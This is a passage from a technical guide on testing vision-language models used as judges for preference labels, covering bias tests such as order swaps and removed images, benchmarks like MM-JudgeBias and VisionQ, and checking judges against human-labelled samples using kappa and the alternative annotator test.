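Matched pairs take effort to make, so a sign of unfamiliarity that needs no labels would be useful. The most direct one is how often similar material occurs in a model's training data. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) counted how often 4,029 concepts appeared in the captions and images of published training sets, and linked those counts to performance. But outsiders can't make such counts for most leading models, and the counts cover individual concepts rather than the comparisons a judge has to make.

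A common substitute is the distance between embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a model converts its inputs. Ouaari and colleagues averaged the embeddings of the clean images and of each damaged set, then measured the distance between the averages. Pixelation, which changed scores most, gave the largest distance (49.3), and brightness, which changed them least, gave the smallest (6.2). A developer can therefore use distance to detect that a model is responding to a change in the images, but not to tell whether the response is wrong. In this study, a large fall in score was often the right response.

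An unfamiliar input can also be a small distance from the training data. According to *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), distance-based methods easily detect inputs that are very unlike the training data but often miss those that are only slightly unlike it. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. A model trained to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart does not need to learn what distinguishes a cat from a dog, so its embeddings of dogs overlap with those of cats. A standard distance measure scored only 0.537 at detecting the dogs, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Even a classifier trained on examples of both familiar and unfamiliar images could not fully separate the harder sets. These experiments used image classifiers, and VLMs learn from far more varied data,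 but a VLM may also fail to encode differences that it did not need to learn in training.

The distance between images also can't show whether a judge's task or standard is unfamiliar. In the workshop with the ten-centimetre rule, the frames could be identical to familiar ones, so the distance would be zero even though the rule was unfamiliar.

### Alignment between images and text

Other measures ask how well a model's image embeddings correspond to its embeddings of the matching text. Gambetti, Soares and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Alignment*, first find the main directions in which the image embeddings vary. For each direction $k$, they calculate the correlation $\rho_k$ between the images and their texts, and weight it by the variance $\lambda_k$ of the images in that direction:

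$$S_{\text{image}\to\text{text}}=\frac{\sum_k \lambda_k|\rho_k|}{\sum_k \lambda_k}$$

They repeat this with the main directions of the text embeddings and average the two results. For 13 general CLIP-type models, the average was 0.602 on everyday photographs with captions and 0.256 on medical images with captions or reports. The measure needs matching texts but no preference labels.

Such a large fall is good evidence that these models connect medical images and text poorly. It is less clear whether the score predicts how well a model will perform a task. Gambetti and colleagues compared the score with performance on retrieval, which is finding the right text for an image or the right image for a text. Across models and datasets, the rank correlation was 0.969 for the medical data but −0.540 for the everyday data. Each figure combines two datasets, which probably explains much of the contrast.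 With 13 models on each dataset, merely scoring the easier dataset above the harder one would give a correlation of about 0.75, and the reverse order would give about −0.75. Gambetti and colleagues attribute the negative figure to a reversal between the two everyday datasets.

A model can also perform poorly despite a high score. PubMedCLIP, a medical model, scored 0.612 on one medical dataset, about the same as general models on everyday photographs, but its top match was right only about 5% of the time. Gambetti and colleagues therefore call alignment necessary but not sufficient for retrieval. Judging between two candidates is even less directly related to alignment than retrieval is, and they tested no judges. A judge is therefore worth testing whatever the score, and more carefully when the score is low.

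### Accuracy at the task itself

A developer could instead ask the judge to do the task. If a model can't determine whether a drawer is open, it probably can't choose between two frames of drawers. This test detects perception failures, but a model can pass it and still judge badly.

Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured how often this happens. They inserted a false visual detail, such as a wrong colour or number, into a correct answer and had the judge compare the two versions. They also asked the judge the visual question directly. Qwen2.5-VL-7B failed to prefer the correct version in 30.5% of comparisons. In 14.0% of comparisons it failed and also answered the direct question wrong, and in 16.4% it failed despite answering that question correctly. Testing it only on the visual questions would therefore miss more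 than half of its judging errors. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) describes the same failure in other judges, and *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), which tested 26 models, treats judging reliably and doing tasks well as separate abilities.

A low task score can also be misleading, because choosing between answers is often easier than producing one, as it was for GPT-5.4 on the videos for blind users.

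Asking the model where it is weak works even less well. In Kim and Moon's tests, models forecast their accuracy on each kind of task, and these forecasts identified the harder of two kinds in 52% of cases, close to chance. GPT-6.1 Terra predicted its overall accuracy almost exactly (86%, against an actual 87%), but it predicted its lowest accuracy for finding small things in large images, where it scored 94%.

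The probability that a model gives to its own answers was a somewhat better guide. Kim and Moon averaged it over five unlabelled questions of each kind and found a correlation of 0.26 with the model's strengths and weaknesses relative to other models, compared with 0.12 for the forecasts. That is still weak, and low confidence doesn't necessarily mean unfamiliarity. Li and colleagues note that a model can be unsure about an ambiguous image of a familiar kind and confidently wrong about an unfamiliar one.

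### Photographic and satellite defects

*SenseBench* (Zhong, An and colleagues, 2026) tests familiarity more directly, using multiple-choice questions about whether a satellite image has a defect, what it is and how severe it is. Some defects, such as blur and compression, also occur in ordinary photographs, while others, such as cloud cover and missing scan lines, come from the way satellites record the ground. On single images, Qwen3-VL-32B answered 70.1% of the questions about photographic defects correctly and 56.4% of those about satellite defects. People scored about 90% and 89%, so the satellite questions were not harder for them.

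Four of the five models trained on satellite images did better on satellite defects than on photographic ones. EarthDial, for example, scored 52.9% on the satellite defects and 46.2% on the photographic ones. If the satellite questions were just harder, these models should have done worse on them too. This suggests that training data matters, although EarthDial still scored below Qwen3-VL-32B on satellite defects.

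But not every VLM has this gap. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 79.5% on photographic defects and 80.1% on satellite ones. And when the questions were about two images of the same place, 11 of the 12 open general models did better on the satellite defects. Qwen3-VL-32B, for example, scored 75.7% on those and 70.3% on the photographic ones. Zhong and colleagues don't explain the reversal, but it may be because a cloud or a missing strip is obvious beside a clear image, while slight blur is still hard to notice. Preference labels also come from comparing two candidates, so a developer who relied on the single-image scores would have expected the wrong kind of defect to cause trouble.

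## Testing whether the judge uses the image and the stated criterion

Park and colleagues found that a judge can perceive a detail correctly and still choose the wrong answer, so a developer has to test the judge's choices as well as its perception. Some of these tests need few or no new human labels. As with matched pairs, the developer changes one thing at a time and knows in advance how the judge should respond.

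| Change | What a sound judge does |
|---|---|
| Swap the order of the candidates | Chooses the same candidate |
| Remove the image | Declines or guesses, if only the image could settle the question |
| Add a false detail to one of two good answers | Prefers the answer without it |
| Make a harmless edit to one candidate | Calls the two equal |
| Ask for the opposite quality | Reverses its choice |

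A judge can pass all of these tests and still apply the wrong standard, for example by preferring the wider opening in the workshop with the ten-centimetre rule.

### Swapping the order

The easiest test is to show the judge each pair twice, in opposite orders. A judge with position bias, a tendency to choose a candidate because of its place in the order, will reverse its choice on some pairs. *AesRM* (2026), a paper on judging how attractive generated videos are, measures how often this happens. UniRM, a general reward model that compares pairs, reversed its choice on 29.9% of pairs in one benchmark and 10.4% in another. Because the rate can differ this much between benchmarks, a developer should measure it on pairs from the intended domain.

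The reversal rate also limits accuracy. When a judge reverses its choice, it is right in only one of the two orders. A judge that reverses on 29.9% of pairs therefore can't average more than about 85% over both orders, even if it is right about every other pair.

*When the Judge Acts* (Seo, 2026) tested judges that pick the best of three or four generated pictures. The 300 prompts describe scenes from ten countries, and people had already rated how well each picture matched its prompt. Qwen3-VL-4B saw each set of pictures in three orders. It picked the first picture in 48.8% of calls, compared with 27.8% expected from random choice, and its choice changed with the order on 59.7% of prompts. For a prompt about a Chilean family lunch, it picked whichever picture came first, so the user would have received a picture rated 0, 0.5 or 0.83 out of 1 depending only on the order.

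On the 121 prompts where this judge picked the same picture in all three orders, its choices rated 0.14 higher than the average candidate. On the other 179, they rated 0.03 lower. But when Seo kept only the consistent choices of an 8-billion-parameter judge with almost no position bias, the filter mostly discarded good choices. On the 59 prompts where the first judge agreed with a second, weaker one, Qwen3-VL-4B's choices rated 0.06 lower than the average candidate. Both judges favoured early positions, so they could agree without either relying much on the pictures.

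A judge that guesses on close pairs will also reverse many of its choices, but without favouring either position. Recording how often each position wins, as well as how often the choice changes, helps distinguish guessing from position bias.

### Removing the image

*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) measures how much judges of written answers gain from the image. Its image reliance score is a judge's accuracy with the image minus its accuracy without it. For six judges on two benchmarks, the score ranged from −1.0 to 4.0 points. On pairs from MLLM-as-a-Judge, GPT-4o was right 66.5% of the time with the image and 65.5% without it.

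The judges may make little use of the image, or the text alone may be enough to decide many of these pairs, as GPT-4V's earlier results without images suggest. To tell these explanations apart, a developer needs pairs that can't be decided without the image.

When the candidates are themselves images, the test is more useful for checking the questions than the judge. Without the images there is nothing to compare, so any judge should fall to chance. If it doesn't, the wording of the questions is probably giving away the answers.

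### A fuller answer that is false

Pairs in which the more detailed answer is wrong are a good test of whether a judge uses the image. To find them, Zou and colleagues asked GPT-4o which of two answers was more informative, meaning more helpful, relevant, deep and detailed. They didn't show GPT-4o the image, and they told it to ignore correctness. They then compared each judge's accuracy when people preferred the more informative answer with its accuracy when people preferred the less informative one.

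GPT-4o was right on 85.3% of the first group and 26.3% of the second, a fall of 59.0 points. Accuracy fell by 52.9 points for Llama 3.2 Vision 90B and 40.6 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-4o's accuracy on the second group was far below the 50% expected from guessing, so it usually chose the answer that people had rejected.

In one example, the question is what a park is called. One answer is that the image doesn't show the name. The other gives a name and falsely claims it is written on a bench. The judge chose the invented name, although the same model, when asked the question directly, replied that the name couldn't be determined.

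The less informative answer was the better one in only 32% of the benchmark's pairs, which hid much of the judges' bias toward informative answers. When Zou and colleagues raised that share to half, the judges' accuracy fell to around 55%. A judge's accuracy can therefore drop in a new domain just because detailed answers are wrong more often there, even if it interprets the new images equally well.

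This informativeness bias is related to a preference for long answers but distinct from it, since GPT-4o's gap was still 44.6 points among pairs of similar length. Telling a judge to ignore length is therefore unlikely to remove the bias.

The size of the gap is less certain than its existence. GPT-4o labeled which answers were more informative, and its labels may match its own preferences as a judge, which would widen its gap. People may also have preferred some of the plainer answers because they were shorter or clearer, not because the others were false. But judges from other companies had large gaps on the same pairs, so neither problem is likely to explain the whole gap.

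Zou and colleagues first tried having the judge answer the question itself and compare both candidates with its own answer. This reduced GPT-4o's gap by 10 points but lowered its overall accuracy from 66.5% to 65.1%, because it began to reject correct details that its own answer had left out. Their remedy, BIRCH, uses the candidates to write the reference:

1. The judge checks each candidate against the image and corrects it. For example, it changes "Boeing 747" to "a commercial airliner" and notes that the image doesn't show the exact model.
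2. It merges the corrected candidates into one answer, called the anchor.
3. It compares the original candidates with the anchor and chooses.

The first two steps take one extra call, which increased the time per pair from 3.9 to 7.5 seconds in a test with a small model. BIRCH raised GPT-4o's accuracy to 75.8%. Across eight judges and two benchmarks, the gains ranged from 2.6 to 9.8 points.

However, GPT-4o reached only 45.3% on pairs where the less informative answer was better, which is still below chance. The gains were also smaller for models with weaker vision, because the judge has to detect an error before it can correct it. BIRCH may therefore help less on infrared images or angiograms than on everyday photographs. All the judges tested date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may have less of the bias.

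### Inserting a known error

A developer can also create a pair with a known answer by putting an error into a good output. Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Seeing Isn't Believing* to build the FOCUS benchmark. Gemini models wrote answers about images and generated pictures from text prompts, then altered these outputs in 40 ways. People checked every alteration and classified about 3,100 as real errors and 992 as harmless. Some of the errors are small, such as changing the strawberries in front of a basket to raspberries or a cupcake's rainbow sprinkles to chocolate ones.

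The four judges were Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5-397B. The table gives the range of their failure rates on the real errors.

| Method | Written answers | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Score one output | 32–44% | 46–55% |
| Score one output on separate criteria | 25–33% | 33–47% |
| Score one output against the original | 15–22% | 22–30% |
| Choose between two outputs | 13–23% | 32–36% |
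| Choose between two outputs on separate criteria | 12–16% | 18–26% |

Choosing between two outputs worked much better than scoring one, which supports using pairs for preference labels. But the rows define failure differently. With single scores, a judge failed if its score didn't change, even if it had detected the error but treated it as too minor to lower the score. With separate criteria, a change in any relevant score counted as detecting the error, so random variation may account for some of the improvement. In a comparison, a judge failed if it didn't choose the original.

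When judges scored written answers one at a time, they most often missed wrong objects, attributes and positions, and misread context or culture. In generated images, the hardest errors to catch were violations of physics or common sense, such as a shadow pointing towards the light. More reasoning didn't reliably help, and it generally made results worse when judges compared outputs. Judges sometimes mentioned an error in their explanation without lowering the score, mostly when scoring one output at a time.

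Judges handled the harmless changes worse when comparing two candidates than when scoring each one alone. With the simplest prompt, they called the two written answers equal only 13% to 18% of the time and the two images equal 20% to 35% of the time. Single scores stayed the same for 43% to 50% of the answers and 55% to 68% of the images. So judges usually prefer one of two equally good candidates, as Luu and colleagues warned, even when allowed to declare a tie. A developer who tests only with real errors would miss this, and the resulting labels would train a reward model on differences in quality that don't exist.

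A simulator makes this test easy for robot frames. A developer can render a scene, push a drawer back two centimetres and render it again. The developer then knows which frame is better, and can make the change smaller until the judge starts to fail. If the developer changes only the colour of the wall, the judge should rate the two frames as equal.

### Removing or replacing other parts of the input

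*MM-JudgeBias* extends the missing-image test to the other parts of the input. A judge first scores an answer from 1 to 10 with the correct question and image, then scores the same answer after one of nine changes. The benchmark has 1,804 samples from 29 sources.

Five of the changes should lower the score: replacing the image with a black one, deleting the question, doing both, substituting an unrelated question, and substituting an unrelated image. The other four shouldn't affect the score. They include adding a description of the image to the question and slightly changing the image's appearance.

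Let $y$ be the original score and $\hat{y}$ the score after the change. Bias-Deviation (BD) measures how far the score falls when it should, as a share of the largest possible fall. Bias-Conformity (BC) measures how well it holds steady when it should:

$$\text{BD}=\text{mean}\left[\frac{\max(y-\hat{y},\,0)}{y-1}\right]\qquad \text{BC}=\text{mean}\left[1-\frac{|y-\hat{y}|}{\max(y-1,\;10-y)}\right]$$

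BD leaves out answers that originally scored 1, since their scores can't fall further. Suppose a judge gives an answer a 9, then a 3 when the image is black. The score has fallen 6 of a possible 8 points, so BD is 0.75. If a harmless change lowers the score from 9 to 8, BC is 1 − 1/8, or 0.875. Both measures are necessary, because a judge that gives every answer an 8 would have a perfect BC of 1 but a BD of 0.

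The table gives BD for four of the 26 models and the average of all of them.

| Judge | Black image | No question | Neither | Unrelated image | Unrelated question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.91 | 0.28 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.91 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Average | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.98 |

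Nearly every judge lowered its scores enough when the answer didn't fit the question, a mismatch that can be detected from the text alone. Far fewer did so when the image was missing or wrong. With neither a question nor an image, GPT-5.1's scores fell by only a fifth of the possible amount. A judge's general ability did not predict these results well. The much smaller Qwen3-VL-8B did better than GPT-5.1 on every change except the unrelated question, where both were perfect.

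In one case, the question is whether figures in a financial report add up, and the substituted image shows elephants. The judge identified the image as unrelated but wrote that this didn't affect the task, and it assessed only whether the answer was consistent with itself.

It may be unreasonable to require a score when the image is missing, so *MM-JudgeBias* repeated the test with three judges and allowed them to reply that they couldn't judge. They did so on 7% to 26% of samples. On the rest, their scores fell even less when something was missing than in the original test. This comparison is somewhat unfair because it leaves out cases in which the judges rightly declined, but it shows that they often gave scores when they should have declined.

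Telling the models to inspect the question, image and answer separately before scoring had a modest effect. The average over all nine changes rose from 0.61 to 0.65 for GPT-5 mini and from 0.66 to 0.73 for Qwen3-VL-8B in its reasoning mode. It hardly changed for LLaVA-Critic-7B, a model trained to judge.

For the changes meant to be harmless, average BC ranged from 0.84 to 0.91. The lowest figure is for altered images, and some of those alterations may not have been harmless. Mirroring, for example, makes text hard to read and can change the right answer to a question about left and right. Anyone who repeats the test should check that each change leaves the right score the same.

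These are also single scores, which may not predict preferences. A more direct test for preference labels is to black out the image for whole pairs and count how many of the judge's choices stay the same. If most stay the same on pairs that can only be decided by looking at the image, the judge isn't using the image.

### VisionQ as a worked example

The tests are more informative in combination, as Vu and colleagues show with their benchmark, VisionQ. The benchmark uses computer vision authors' claims as its answer key. Each of its 309 questions has two to four crops from a published figure, with method names removed, and the judge has to pick the best one on a single criterion, such as how well it preserves thin structures.

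Of 21 judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 68.6%. GPT-5.5 reached 63%, Claude Opus 4.6 reached 58%, and Grok-4.20 came last with 39.8%. Guessing would give 32.2%, because many questions have more than two options. Programs that rate general image quality scored at most 41.7%, so the better judges were using more than general image quality.

Vu and colleagues then ran their tests on six judges. The first three columns give the percentage of answers that matched the authors' claims, and the last gives the percentage of questions on which the judge chose the same crop in every order tested.

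| Judge | Normal | Blank images | No criterion | Same crop in all orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B | 45.6 | 29.8 | 39.5 | 20.4 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 53.7 | 30.1 | 52.1 | 41.1 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 56.0 | 26.9 | 51.8 | 51.5 |
| MiMo v2.5 | 58.6 | 27.8 | 55.3 | 44.3 |
| GPT-5.3-codex | 61.2 | 30.4 | 52.4 | 51.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9 | 31.1 | 63.8 | 64.7 |

With blank images, all six judges' accuracy fell to about chance, so they weren't getting the answers from the wording of the questions. To check whether the judges had memorised the published figures, Vu and colleagues mirrored every crop for three of them. Accuracy changed by less than two points, which makes memorisation less likely, though a model might recognise a mirrored figure.

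Even Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its choice on more than a third of the questions when the order changed, and Gemma-4-E4B kept the same crop on only 20.4%, not far above the 13.8% expected from guessing. Each judge's accuracy, averaged over all the orders, was still within four points of its normal score because gains and losses mostly cancelled out, as in the idiom experiment.

Part of this is general instability rather than a response to the order. Mirroring shouldn't affect which output is best, but Gemini changed 11% of its answers after mirroring and Gemma-4-31B changed 28.5%. Gemma-4-E4B changed about a fifth of its answers on a related test set when it ran on a different type of graphics processor. Repeating the original questions unchanged gives a baseline for such changes.

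### Removing the criterion

Vu and colleagues replaced each question with "Which output is better overall?" and found that the six judges kept between 86% and 97% of their accuracy. They conclude that current judges make little use of the stated criterion.

But the result may have another explanation. The reference answer is always the authors' own method or a variant of it, and a new method may well beat older ones in most respects. If the same output is best on sharpness, shape and overall quality, a judge that follows the criterion perfectly will choose it with or without the criterion. Vu and colleagues acknowledge that an older method never wins, so the benchmark can't show whether a judge would switch to a different output when the criterion changes.

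A further test with small models somewhat supports their conclusion. Replacing the criterion with an unrelated one changed about 27% of Gemma-4-E4B's answers, while rewording the original changed 15%. The criterion had some effect, but the model was no more accurate with the correct criterion than with none. Whether larger judges behave the same way is unknown.

A more basic problem with using the authors' claims as the answer key is that authors have a reason to see their own output as the best. Two people who work with computer vision therefore answered 126 of the questions without knowing the key. On the 88 questions where both made a choice, one picked the authors' winner 62.5% of the time and the other 68.2%. They chose the same crop on 62 of the 88 (70.5%), but on 15 of those 62 it wasn't the authors' winner.

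So the key is much better than chance, but a judge could disagree with it and be right. On ten questions, none of the 21 judges chose the key's winner, and typically 17 of them chose the same other crop. The two people answered six of those ten questions, and on four of the six at least one of them agreed with the judges. Gemini matched the key on 71.4% of the 126 questions, more often than either person did. This doesn't show that Gemini judges better than people, partly because one of the two people answered "cannot tell" on 30% of the questions.

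Some of the disagreement also came from the missing starting image. When Vu and colleagues added that image and the full question, accuracy rose by 5 to 10 points for the five larger judges but fell by nearly 9 points for Gemma-4-E4B, which seems to have processed the extra images poorly.

### Training on every order

Vu and colleagues also trained Gemma-4-E4B on a larger set of questions of the same kind. They used direct preference optimisation, which makes a model more likely to give the preferred of two responses. The two responses contained the same sentence of evidence and differed only in the option letter. The options for each question appeared in several orders, with the winning option in each position equally often, so that the model couldn't do well by favouring one position.

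The resulting VisionQ-Judge correctly answered 61.0% of 538 questions from papers it hadn't seen, up from 50.4%. Training without reordered questions raised accuracy by only 2.0 points, compared with 7.3 points when training included one reordered copy of each question and 10.6 when it included the full set of orders. The versions with more orders also had more training examples, which may explain part of the difference.

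To see what training had changed, Vu and colleagues moved every output along by one position. The original model chose the same position after the shift on 53.5% of questions, and VisionQ-Judge did so on 27.5%. Training reduced position bias, but it didn't make the model use the criterion, since VisionQ-Judge was just as accurate when asked only which output was better overall.

A developer can get nearly the same gain without training. Averaging the original model's probabilities for each output over all orders raised its accuracy by 9.7 points, but required 2.8 calls per question instead of one. Counting its votes in each order made it less accurate, because its choices were so scattered that many votes were tied. Averaging requires the probabilities, which not every provider offers. It may be cheaper for a single round of labelling, while training makes more sense for a judge that has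 to label many thousands of pairs.

### Criteria that favour different candidates

To test whether a judge follows the stated criterion, a developer needs pairs in which different criteria favour different candidates. *Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025) includes such pairs of written answers about images. For example, one answer may reason more clearly while the other makes fewer false claims about the image. Nine doctoral students compared the answers on one criterion at a time. The benchmark has 1,425 of these judgments on 425 pairs, and in 315 of the pairs at least two criteria favour different answers.

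Xiong and colleagues use three measures. The first is the share of pairs on which a judge is right about every criterion. The second is the share of pairs with conflicting criteria on which the judge changes its choice for at least one conflict. The third is the share of individual conflicts in which the judge is right about both criteria. A judge that ignores the criterion always scores zero on the third measure, because one choice can't match two opposite labels. Guessing would score about 25%.

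Of 25 models from 2025 or earlier, the best judged every criterion correctly on 32.8% of pairs for open-ended tasks such as captioning. On reasoning tasks, the best result was 53.2%. Accuracy on single criteria is higher, because a pair has more than three criteria on average and one mistake is enough to fail. It would be roughly 72% and 83%, respectively, if mistakes on different criteria were independent. Xiong and colleagues had also removed pairs on which three strong judges agreed about overall quality, so ordinary pairs should be easier.

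Models trained as judges on overall preferences got better at assessing whether an answer was grounded in the image, but not at following criteria in general. This fits the VisionQ-Judge result. If the training labels record only which candidate is better, training does little to teach a model that the answer can depend on the criterion.

A small version of this test needs no human labels. A developer can render two frames in a simulator, one with the drawer wide open and a cup knocked over, and the other with the drawer half open and the cup upright. The judge should choose the first frame when asked which drawer is more open, and the second when asked which drawer is less open or which scene is less disturbed. If it chooses the same frame all three times, it is not using the stated criterion.

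## Checking the judge against a sample labelled by people

These tests can expose a faulty judge, but a judge that passes them may still be unreliable. Repeating a query shows even less, because it reveals only random errors, and a judge that always makes the same mistake looks perfectly consistent. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small text models score 300 answers from 0 to 100, three times each. LLaMA-3-8B gave 97.3% of the answers the same score every time, and Qwen2.5-7B did so for 92.3%. Yet their scores correlated only weakly (0.275 and 0.340) with the average scores of nine people, who agreed with one another almost perfectly (0.967). LLaMA's scores were also 23 points too high on average. A current VLM would probably do better, since these are old, weak judges and they were scoring answers from GPT-2.

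To measure how often a judge is right, a developer needs a check set. This is a sample of pairs from the intended domain that people label and the developer uses only to test the judge.

### Drawing the pairs

The pairs should come from the same process that will supply the training pairs. For the drawer task, that means using frames from the policy at several stages of its training, not from tidy demonstrations. Only a few pairs should come from each attempt, because 200 pairs from four attempts repeat the same lighting and clumsy grasps, and so carry less information than 200 pairs from 200 attempts.

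Researchers often compare a judge with experts on a convenience sample, meaning whatever items were easy to get, according to *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026). *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends choosing the items at random instead, tuning the judge on separate data, and collecting at least 30 human labels per condition.

Thirty labels are too few to measure agreement precisely. If the judge agrees with people on a share $p$ of $n$ independent pairs, the 95% margin of error is about

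$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If the judge agrees with people on 80% of the labelled pairs, the 95% margin of error is plus or minus 14 percentage points for 30 pairs and 5.5 for 200. Halving the margin takes four times as many pairs, so reducing it to 2.8 points would take 800.

The margin of error is much wider for a small group within the check set. Suppose a judge is right on 85% of familiar pairs and 55% of unfamiliar ones, and one pair in ten is unfamiliar. Its overall score is 82%, which looks good even though its accuracy on unfamiliar pairs is close to chance. A random sample of 200 would contain only about 20 unfamiliar pairs. For a group of 20, the margin is 17.5 points at 80% agreement and 22 points at 55%.

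The developer can fix this by deliberately including rare kinds of pair in the sample. With 100 familiar and 100 unfamiliar pairs, the margins of error are 7 and 10 points, small enough to tell 85% from 55%. The developer must then weight the two results by how common each kind is in training, because the plain average of 70% describes neither group nor the training mix. The weighted total is still 82%, with a margin of 6.4 points instead of 5.3, which is a small loss of precision for finding the judge's weakness on unfamiliar pairs.

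### Getting labels worth comparing with

The annotators must be able to see the difference they are labelling. Anyone can tell whether a drawer is open, but only someone who can read angiograms can label them. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, recommend using experts where possible. If only one expert is available, they suggest also recruiting less qualified annotators and testing whether the judge matches the expert better than those annotators do.

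Annotators also shouldn't know which system produced each candidate or what the judge chose. Seeing the judge's choice can sway their own. In an experiment with 410 annotators reported in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), people who saw a model's suggested labels adopted many of them and worked no faster. Grading the model against the resulting labels raised its F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, by as much as 0.56 for some labels.

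Some published checks break this rule by showing people the judge's scores. *RobustMAD* (2026), a benchmark on spotting defects in industrial images, gave five experts the correct answer and GPT-5's score and explanation for each of 370 answers, then asked them whether they agreed, yes or no. They agreed 93.8% of the time, but they might have given quite different scores if they hadn't seen GPT-5's. *RobustMAD* acknowledges that blind scoring reduces this bias, but argues that giving five separate scores to each answer would have been too laborious. That defence is weaker for preference pairs, since choosing between two candidates takes little effort.

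A judge's answers can still be useful after people have labelled the examples themselves. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a text-labelling project, annotators saw the model's output only after making their own first decision, and an expert then reviewed the disagreements. In several cases, the model had found examples that the annotators had missed. A developer who does this should also keep the original labels, because if the review covers only disagreements, every correction moves the labels towards the judge, and errors that both made go undetected.

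Each pair needs several labels, ideally three or more. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) shows that the number of labels affects the result. It estimates the effective size of a panel of 32 model judges, which is roughly the number of people the panel is equivalent to. The typical effective size was between 3.4 and 4.4 with five human labels per item as the reference, and between 4.2 and 6.5 with all 100 available labels, although the judges' answers had not changed.

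The form should also let people say that neither candidate is better. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, give three reasons why people's labels differ: they interpret the task differently, lose concentration, or find more than one answer reasonable but have to pick one. In the last case, a judge may pick the other reasonable answer, which an ordinary check counts as an error. When they compared five commercial models as judges of toxic text, the judge chosen by the usual method performed 34% worse than the one chosen by allowing for this ambiguity.

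That experiment used ratings of single texts, but the problem is at least as likely with pairs. A check set for the drawer task could therefore let people choose from four answers: the first frame is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or the images don't show enough to tell. The developer can then report how often the judge is right when people see a difference, and separately how often it reports one when they don't.

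### Agreement and kappa

Agreement is the share of pairs on which the judge and the reference label make the same choice. Cohen's kappa, the chance-corrected measure mentioned earlier, is

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the judge and the human labellers each picked answers at random but kept their actual rates for each answer. With two options in random order and no ties, $p_e$ is about 0.5, so 80% agreement gives a kappa of 0.6.

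Adjusting for chance agreement matters more when one answer is common. Suppose people and the judge each call 80% of pairs equal and split the rest evenly between the two candidates. Chance agreement is then 0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1², or 0.66, so the same 80% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.41. A judge that called every pair equal would also agree with people on 80% of pairs, but its kappa would be 0. Kappa depends on how common each answer is, so comparisons are safest between kappas from the same check set.

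Neither measure shows the direction of the judge's errors, but the check set does. In the earlier example of a judge biased towards model B's style, people preferred model A on 60% of prompts, while the judge picked A on only 42%. It was right on 60% of the prompts where people preferred A and on 85% of the others. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses human labels to estimate these two rates and correct for the bias. The standard correction, (0.42 + 0.85 − 1) / (0.60 + 0.85 − 1), recovers the true 60%. This can correct a comparison between two models, but it doesn't identify which labels are wrong, so they remain in the data used to train a reward model.

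### When people are wrong too

Errors in the reference labels usually lower a judge's score. If people err on 10% of pairs and a judge errs independently on 20%, both are right on 72% of pairs and both are wrong on 2%, so they agree on only 74%, even though the judge is right on 80%. Collecting more labels per pair reduces the effect. The table gives the expected agreement for two judges, assuming two options, people who are each right on 90% of pairs, and independent errors.

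| Reference label | Judge right on 80% | Judge right on 90% |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 74% | 82% |
| Majority of three people | 78% | 88% |
| Always correct | 80% | 90% |

Two such people would agree on 82% of pairs. The second judge is only as accurate as one person, yet it agrees with the majority on 88% of pairs. As with WorldSolver, the higher figure doesn't mean the judge is better than people. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) reports the same pattern for a text judge, with the same explanation. A fair comparison measures the judge and each person against the same reference, made from other people's labels.

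The comparison also needs enough pairs. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.395 between two people on 30 text items, and 0.405 to 0.469 between them and the judge. The paper attributes most of the disagreement to ambiguous cases rather than to a systematic failure of the judge. That may be right, but if chance agreement was about half, the 95% margin of error on the kappa between the two people is roughly ±0.3, so the judge could be clearly better or clearly worse than a second person.

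It is also optimistic to assume that the judge and the people make errors independently. If the judge makes all of the people's mistakes plus an equal number of its own, it is still right on 80% of pairs, but agreement rises from 74% to 90%. Their mistakes may overlap like this when a detail is too small for either to notice. More labels from the same kind of annotator won't reveal the overlap. For at least part of the check set, the developer needs a reference that doesn't depend on looking at the same image, such as the drawer's position in the simulator.

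### The alternative annotator test

An agreement figure doesn't settle whether a judge is good enough to use. Calderon and colleagues' test replaces that question with a narrower one, whether the judge represents a group of annotators about as well as one of its own members does. It needs at least three people who label the same items, usually 50 to 100 of them. For preference pairs, it works as follows:

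1. Set aside one annotator, Ana. For each pair, calculate the share of the other annotators who made the same choice as Ana, and the share who made the same choice as the judge.
2. Find the proportion of pairs on which the judge's share is at least as high as Ana's, $\rho_{\text{judge}}$, and the proportion on which Ana's is at least as high as the judge's, $\rho_{\text{Ana}}$. Pairs with equal shares count towards both.
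3. Use a t-test to check whether $\rho_{\text{judge}}$ is reliably higher than $\rho_{\text{Ana}}-\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a tolerance chosen in advance. If it is, the judge beats Ana.
4. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for the extra chances of a lucky win.
5. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the annotators.

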